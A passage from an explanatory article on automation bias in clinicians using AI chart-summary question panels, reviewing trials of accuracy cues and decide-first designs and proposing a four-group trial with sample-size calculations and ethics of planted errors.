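An average figure is also the same for every answer, so it has the weakness of a constant disclaimer. It could also reduce checking. A doctor who reads that 98% of a panel's answers about medications are safe may decide she doesn't need to open the April letter. Such figures usually come from test questions, and a panel may do worse on a chart with missing or contradictory records.

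A 2026 trial in Lahore, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, let 72 physicians consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light that rated the advice by averaging three other models' assessments. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the cues.

This is the most direct evidence that a signal on the screen can help physicians use a language model's advice. But the same physicians saw both cues, so the trial can't show whether the statement, the light or the combination helped. To separate them, researchers would need two more groups, one with only the statement and one with only the light. The difference matters because a sentence about accuracy is free, whereas the light requires three more models to assess the advice. In a chart panel, those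 models would also have to read the record, which would add cost and delay.

The light may have helped physicians without making them more careful. It gave them, in effect, a second opinion from three models, and they could score higher just by following its colour. That benefit is real but depends on the light being right.

### When the light is wrong

A green light on a wrong answer is more dangerous than a red light on a correct one, because it gives the doctor a reason not to check the answer. A mistaken red light leads her to check unnecessarily or to reject good information.

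Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong. Without an accuracy light, the doctor checks a random 30% of the answers against the record and leaves 14 of the 20 errors unchecked. With a light, she checks every answer marked red but only 10% of those marked green. The light marks 5% of the correct answers red.

| Wrong answers the light marks red | Chance a red answer is wrong | Chance a green answer is wrong | Wrong answers left unchecked |
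|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 22% | 0.6% | about 5 |
| 4 of 20 | 7.5% | 1.7% | about 14 |
| 1 of 20 | 2% | 2% | about 17 |

The good light in the first row prevents most of the missed errors and halves the number of checks. The light in the second row saves her the same amount of work but leaves as many errors unchecked as having no light. The light in the last row is no more informative than a constant disclaimer, and it leaves her worse off because she trusts it.

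Like a second answer from the panel, a light based on other models can't reveal an error that all the models share. If the April letter were missing from the loaded records, the light on the apixaban answer would be green.

Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose the software loaded the letter but only one of the three models used it. If that model rates the answer 20 out of 100 and the other two rate it 95, the average is 70, which might still count as green. For chart questions, it would be safer to show the doctor that one model's rating differed and which entry it was based on.

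Another cue highlights the words a model was least certain of as it wrote. Bo and colleagues tested this on the logic questions. The share of participants who followed wrong advice fell from 56% to 38%, but the share who followed right advice also seemed to fall, from 66% to 52%. Participants with the highlighting gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

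Highlighting shows how predictable each word was, which is a poor guide to whether a chart answer is out of date. When a model copies "apixaban stopped in March" from a clear note, each word is likely to be predictable even if the note is out of date. Citations are a similarly limited accuracy cue.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming her own view may anchor on it, meaning she starts from the AI's conclusion and adjusts too little. Forming her own view first gives her something to compare with the AI's answer.

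In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance of a recommendation. In an online experiment with 199 people, some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Over-reliance was lower with these designs than when the AI's suggestion and explanation simply appeared. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

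A panel shows answers only on request, so it may already provide some of this protection, but the doctor may have anchored on the summary before she opens it.

Xuhai Xu of Columbia University led a more recent experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's department of biomedical informatics. Both the public and the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

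Physicians' overall accuracy nevertheless held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while wrong explanations lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%. Columbia DBMI attributes this difference to clinical experience, since medical students deferred to wrong advice more than practising doctors did. That experience would probably help less with a question about what an unfamiliar patient's chart contains.

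Everett and colleagues found no advantage in having physicians decide before seeing the AI's analysis. Their 70 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six fictional patients with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also compare its analysis with the physician's and discuss the comparison with them.

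| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input | 11% | 33% |

The physicians in the second group scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, so the AI helped whether it came before or after the physicians' own assessment. The three-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference under about 10 points. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for patients.

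These results do not contradict the Columbia experiment. The AI alone averaged 87% in the trial, so a design that increased deference to it would tend to raise scores. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so their trial provides little evidence about how well each group would have resisted wrong advice. Still, among physicians who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

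The physician-first design also had a flaw that a panel could easily share. The system received the physician's answers along with the case and seems to have anchored on them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently, so its second opinion partly repeated the physician's own. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not.

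Deciding first is not a reliable safeguard even without this flaw. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing advice, and the group without an added safeguard still followed wrong advice on the logic questions 56% of the time. The students tested by Kıyak and colleagues also answered first, but changed their diagnosis only about 15% of the time. People's trust in the AI and the difficulty of the question probably matter at least as much as whether they answer first.

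### How a panel could ask for the clinician's own reading

A panel could ask for the clinician's view and keep it from the model:

1. The doctor asks whether the patient is on a blood thinner.
2. The panel asks what she expects and why, with "I don't know" as an option.
3. The software stores her reply without sending it to the model.
4. The model answers from the chart.
5. The panel shows both answers and, if they differ, opens the relevant notes.

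This would suit a doctor who already knows the patient. If she remembers the April letter and the panel's answer is that the patient stopped apixaban in March, the conflict is obvious and she has a good reason to open the record. She would also have a note of what she believed beforehand, so she couldn't later persuade herself that she had agreed with the panel all along.

It fits much worse when she opened the panel because she had not read the chart, since she then has no view of her own to give. If she relies on the summary, she will write that he is off blood thinners. The panel's answer will match, and a clinician and an AI will seem to agree when both statements come from the same March note. Being asked for her view could make her more confident in the error.

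A clinician asked to decide before seeing the panel's answer could honestly choose "I don't know", but then she would have nothing to compare with the answer. She could read the chart first, but then she would hardly need the panel. If the question appeared every time, many clinicians would probably type anything to get past it, much as they click through alerts. A large share of requests ask for a summary, and for these it is hard to say what a clinician should decide in advance.

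A panel could ask the question only in a few situations where an error would be dangerous, such as when a patient takes blood thinners before a procedure. It could also ask the clinician what she would expect based on facts other than the summary's claim, such as the patient's atrial fibrillation. If she wrote down that he would normally need a blood thinner, she still wouldn't know what he takes, but "stopped in March" would then be a surprising answer that needs an explanation.

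Another option is to have the clinician decide after seeing the evidence but before seeing the model's conclusion. The panel would show the dated entries about blood thinners, newest first, and she could work out the answer herself or click to reveal it. Bo and colleagues tested something similar when they removed the final answer from GPT-4o's advice and left only the reasoning. On the logic questions, participants followed wrong advice 37% of the time instead of 56%. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that difference could be due to chance. They took considerably longer.

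Reading three dated entries should take less effort than solving a logic puzzle, so the burden might be smaller for a chart question. The panel might also use time that clinicians already spend waiting. Yeh and colleagues report that Scout takes a median of about 40 seconds to complete a task, and more than two and a half minutes for the slowest tenth of tasks. If the software showed each relevant entry as soon as it found it, the doctor could read the April letter while the model was still writing its answer.

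## How to test whether a panel helps or harms

Researchers could test whether a panel helps clinicians check a summary by randomly giving some clinicians a summary alone and others the same summary with a panel. Nobody appears to have published or registered such a trial. Current trials compare an AI tool with ordinary chart review and mainly measure workload and time.

### What current trials measure

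The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested Epic's chart summaries with 284 outpatient clinicians for 90 days in early 2026. Half received the summary tool and half worked as usual. Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization* reports that use was optional and that each summary could cover at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words).

The registration for UCLA's trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool to Reduce Ambulatory Provider Cognitive Task Load*, lists self-reported task load as the main outcome. Other outcomes include time spent in the record system, professional fulfilment, usability and patient experience. None of the outcomes shows whether clinicians caught errors.

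Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in August, and Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises them. Task load fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale and burnout scores fell slightly, but the tool saved only 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Clinicians interacted with 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries, and that share fell from 21.5% in the first month of the trial to 10.5% in the third. Of the users, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations.

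Oddly, workload fell even though clinicians ignored most of the summaries and saved almost no time. Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings. The Australian prescribing experiment also showed that a lower workload does not prove safe use.

Yesil Science argues that clinicians who worry about accuracy have to double-check every summary. Some may have done so, but others may have stopped using the summaries or kept using them despite their worries. The average time saving of 1.2 seconds can't show which happened, because it could be the net result of less time spent reading notes and more time spent checking the AI.

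The University of North Carolina (UNC) is testing a summary tool from the company Evidently on about 150 outpatient specialists. Half get the tool at once and half wait eight weeks, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden (Evidently)*. The outcomes are again workload, time and user experience, and UNC has not posted results. Shah and colleagues note that Evidently also sells a chat interface. If participants can use it, the trial will measure the combined effect of the summaries and the chat.

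Duke's Scout trial came closest to testing a panel, but it compared Scout with the chart alone. Gao and colleagues chose the trial's sample size to detect a 25% cut in time and an 8-point drop in workload, which required only 20 participants. They call for more work on errors of omission and commission.

### A trial with four groups

A better trial would have four groups, all with full access to the chart.

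| Group | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | – | How often clinicians go wrong without AI |
| Summary | Chart only | The effect of the summary |
| Summary and panel | Summary | The effect of adding a panel |
| Summary, panel and citations | Summary and panel | The effect of adding citations |

Participants would be practising clinicians who have never met the patients. For each patient, they would make a decision that depends on facts in the chart, such as whether to go ahead with a lumbar puncture. The chart-only group would have no AI errors to catch, so researchers would have to score whether each decision was right. In the other groups, researchers could also count the AI errors that clinicians corrected or flagged.

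The summaries should contain both unsupported claims and omissions. Omissions seem to matter at least as much. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries and reported 46 omissions and five hallucinations. Researchers could select errors by how much harm they would do. Stanford's AI judge rates errors on a scale from no harm to death, though physicians should confirm the ratings.

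Some summaries should contain no planted errors. Otherwise a clinician could score perfectly by rejecting everything, and researchers would not notice if a panel made people distrust true statements.

Researchers have to decide how the panel will respond when a clinician asks about an error planted in the summary. If they change only the summary, a working panel will often find the correct fact in the chart. If they withhold a letter containing that fact from both the summary and the panel, but leave it in the chart, the panel will probably repeat the mistake. A trial needs both kinds of cases, because a panel could help in one and harm in the other.

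Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians catch 60% of errors with a summary alone. With a panel, they catch 85% of the errors that the panel contradicts but only 35% of those it repeats. If *r* is the share of errors that the panel repeats, the overall share they catch is

$$C(r)=0.85(1-r)+0.35\,r$$

The panel helps if *r*, the share of summary errors it repeats, is below half, and harms if *r* is above half. At exactly half, clinicians would catch 60% of the errors with or without the panel, so a trial that reported only the total would show no effect. Researchers should therefore report cases where the panel repeats the error separately from cases where it doesn't. Before the trial, they could estimate *r* by asking the panel about known errors in its hospital's summaries.

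### Recording the first judgement

Researchers need to know what clinicians believed before the panel answered. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, draws on a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count the cases in which a wrong answer from the system overrides a correct first judgement. According to the study, this helps separate automation bias from other errors in reasoning.

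In a panel trial, the best time to record this judgement is after the clinician reads the summary but before she opens the panel. RAIR would then measure how often a correct panel answer led her to drop a false belief she got from the summary, and RSR would measure how often she kept a justified doubt when the panel repeated the summary's error.

Neither fraction includes cases in which both the summary and the panel misled the clinician. For those cases, researchers should count how often she opened the chart anyway and found the error.

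Asking people for a first judgement may change how they use AI, so the study should ask only a random subsample. Comparing the subsample with everyone else would show whether asking affected the number of errors caught.

Clinicians should also rate their confidence in each final answer, so that researchers can see how sure clinicians were when they missed an error. They should give the rating after making the decision, because the question "How sure are you?" might prompt them to check.

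Time should be measured from the software's logs, not participants' estimates. Stanford University reports that physicians in its discharge summary pilot believed they had saved more than 10 minutes per summary, but the logs showed they had saved three at most. Timing searching and reading source notes separately would also show which of the two a panel shortens.

### How many clinicians the trial needs

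Imagine that the panel repeats 80% of the planted errors. In the invented example above, adding the panel would then reduce the share of errors caught from 60% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), each group needs about 170 independent decisions:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times0.40+0.45\times0.55)}{(0.60-0.45)^2}\approx170$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The other part of the numerator measures how much the results vary by chance.

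But decisions by the same clinician are not independent, because a careful doctor tends to catch many errors and a hurried one few. If each clinician faces *m* planted errors and the correlation between her results is *ρ*, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With eight errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. Each group then needs about 289 decisions, or 37 clinicians, and the four groups together need 148 clinicians. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

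| Drop in errors caught | Planted errors per clinician | Correlation | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 8 | 0.1 | 37 |
| 60% to 45% | 4 | 0.1 | 56 |
| 60% to 45% | 16 | 0.1 | 27 |
| 60% to 45% | 8 | 0.3 | 66 |
| 60% to 50% | 8 | 0.1 | 82 |

Thirty-seven clinicians per group would be enough for the main comparison, between the summary with and without a panel. If the researchers gave all three comparisons equal weight and corrected for multiple comparisons, they would need 49 per group. Results for particular kinds of error would be less precise. If four of the eight errors were omissions, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or larger for omissions alone.

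The first judgements would provide even less data. If 12 clinicians in the panel group recorded them, they would make 96 decisions about planted errors. If 60% of the first judgements were right and the panel repeated 80% of the errors, only about 46 of those decisions would count towards RSR. The CORA experiment had 48, which left wide uncertainty.

The planted errors also have to vary between clinicians, because if everyone saw the same eight, the result might depend on one that was unusually easy to spot. Researchers could draw eight errors for each clinician from a larger pool and use every chart in every group. Gao and colleagues allowed for differences between charts by including each patient in their statistical model.

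Choosing the share of cases with errors is harder. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the mammogram experiment as the closest human precedent for its own test of AI agents. In that experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. At that rate, a clinician would need about 27 cases to see eight errors. If each case took 9.67 minutes, the average without Scout in Duke's trial, that would take more than four hours. At a more realistic error rate of one case in ten, she would need 80 cases and about 13 hours.

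A practical trial will therefore contain far more errors than clinicians meet on a ward. Participants who notice a few early may become more suspicious than usual, so the trial would probably underestimate automation bias. Starting with a run of correct summaries, as in the mammogram experiment, would help, but one afternoon can't reproduce months of mostly correct answers. Researchers would therefore need to test experienced panel users as well as new ones.

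### What the logs of a live panel can show

Hospitals that already have a panel can study its logs. Shah and colleagues, who built ChatEHR at Stanford, warn that as users get used to AI-generated text, "verification behaviors may erode". They call for monitoring whether and how often users view source documents, and plan to add citations that link each fact to its exact place in the record. Shah Lab's public page, updated in August 2026, breaks down ChatEHR's use by role, service line, time and task, but gives no figures for source views.

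Source views are the most useful of the common log measures, but a clinician may open a note to copy a paragraph, or open it and miss the relevant sentence. She may also be able to read the whole passage on a citation card without opening the note. A falling rate of source views could also mean that she has learned which answers need checking.

Counting only the notes opened after an answer can make a panel look better than it is. Suppose a doctor used to read ten notes before treating a new patient. With the panel she reads three, two of them through citations. A report on the panel would show frequent checking, although she now reads far less of the chart. The hospital should also count all the notes clinicians open for each patient, and compare that number with the count for clinicians who don't have the panel.

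Edits are easy to count, but a low count can mean either a good draft or a careless reader, as the NYU Langone experiment showed. The count can also depend on how much effort an edit takes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. A clinician who acts on a panel answer may also have nothing to edit.

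Hospitals could also count questions that challenge the summary, such as a request for entries that conflict with it, although asking such a question doesn't verify the summary. More challenges might mean that clinicians are thinking critically, or that the summaries have got worse. The count could also rise without clinicians having more doubts, for example if Stanford added such a question to the prompt library it keeps for users.

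A better approach is to link the log to a review of the answers, which would show directly how clinicians respond to real errors. Reviewers would take a random sample, find the wrong answers, and check whether the clinician opened a note that contradicted each one and what she did next. In the Kenyan study, physicians similarly reviewed clinic records and traced harmful recommendations into the final documentation.

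Errors are rare, so finding enough of them to study takes a lot of review. If 2% of answers are wrong, reviewers need to check about 5,000 answers to find 100 errors. The VeriFact clinicians took nearly two and a half minutes per claim. At that pace, the review would take about 200 hours even if each answer contained only one claim. An AI judge could choose answers for review, but the sample would then miss errors that the judge does not flag.

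The hospital also has to keep the records the model used and the summary the clinician read. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a proposed design for chart summaries, lets the software discard the source records after it writes the summary. This protects privacy, but a reviewer then can't tell whether the model had the April letter. In the UCLA trial, the summaries were not stored in the patient's chart, so without another copy nobody could later see what the clinician had read.

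### Assigning the panel at random in live care

Logs are more informative if the hospital decides at random who gets the panel first. *EHRSummarizer* recommends that hospitals be able to switch a panel off, because follow-up questions can add risk. A hospital with this switch could keep summaries for everyone, turn the panel on for a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and give it to the rest after eight weeks. Comparing the two halves during those weeks avoids self-selection, because clinicians who choose to use a panel may differ from those who don't.

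Such a trial could measure how much of the chart people read, but it would have trouble measuring errors caught because clinicians might rarely open the panel. The rate of interaction in the UCLA trial was 14.2%. If clinicians used the panel at that rate, a 15-point drop in the share of errors caught would shrink to about two points across all summaries. Detecting the smaller drop would take about 50 times as many decisions, each involving an error that reviewers had found. Comparing only the clinicians who chose to use the panel would reintroduce the self-selection.

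### Why ratings and average accuracy are not enough

Ratings can't reveal automation bias, because clinicians don't report errors they haven't noticed. They may even give a wrong answer a thumbs-up, as the doctor might if she were pleased to have found the March sentence about apixaban so quickly.

Ratings also vary with the kind of request, so an overall rating could rise just because clinicians started asking different things. At Stanford, 95.6% of ratings were positive for questions about barriers to discharge, compared with 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history. Phrasing also seemed to matter for these history summaries, with 77.3% of ratings positive when clinicians phrased the request as a question and 67.3% when they asked for a summary.

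Average accuracy also misses automation bias because clinicians can score well by copying a panel that is usually right. Suppose a panel is right about 980 of 1,000 facts. A clinician who copies every answer will score 98%, only two points below one who checks every answer perfectly. If the copier were also a little better at some other part of the task, her total might be higher.

Average quality scores have the same weakness. If one answer in 20 fell from 9 points to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.4, which is within the half-point loss that Duke's trial allowed. The trial's averages showed no sign of such a drop, but researchers looking for dangerous errors would need to count very low scores separately.

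*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that the model's treatment guidance in the Kenyan clinics followed local guidelines in 99% of encounters. A hospital that monitored only this figure would have missed the harmful recommendations that reached the clinicians' final documentation.

### Is it ethical to plant errors?

In a simulation with fictional or anonymised charts, planted errors put no patient at risk, but researchers can't be fully open with participants. Clinicians who knew that eight of 27 summaries contained a dangerous mistake would look much harder than they do at work. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone at the start that the AI text may contain errors, but not how many, and to go through every error at the end, because a participant might otherwise remember a false dose as true.

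Participants also need protection from their employers, because a list of doctors who missed errors could damage careers. UNC promises its participants that supervisors will not learn who took part and that taking part will not affect their employment. A trial with planted errors should make the same promises about individual scores.

Planting errors in the summaries of real patients is much harder to justify. If the hospital deliberately told the doctor that her patient had stopped taking apixaban, and she believed it, the patient could bleed around the spine. Hiding the April letter from the AI would be just as dangerous. The patient would gain nothing from the test, and a patient who arrived confused could not consent to it.

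Software could reveal the planted error before the doctor signed an order, but she might already have told a colleague that the procedure was safe. A technical fault could also leave the error on the screen. Once clinicians learned that their hospital inserted false statements, they might start rejecting true ones.

Hospitals could put fictional patients into the live system instead. This is safer, but it takes clinicians' time away from real patients, and clinicians may notice that a fictional patient is not on the ward. Studying naturally occurring errors avoids deception, but reviewers who find an error in a current patient's chart have to warn the treating clinician rather than wait to see whether she notices it.

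The safest realistic option is probably to reuse the panel's past mistakes. A hospital would collect wrong answers its panel had given, de-identify the charts, and show both in a simulation to clinicians who had never treated those patients. The errors would be believable because they were real. But the collection would include only mistakes that someone had already discovered, so researchers would still have to plant some of the subtler omissions themselves.
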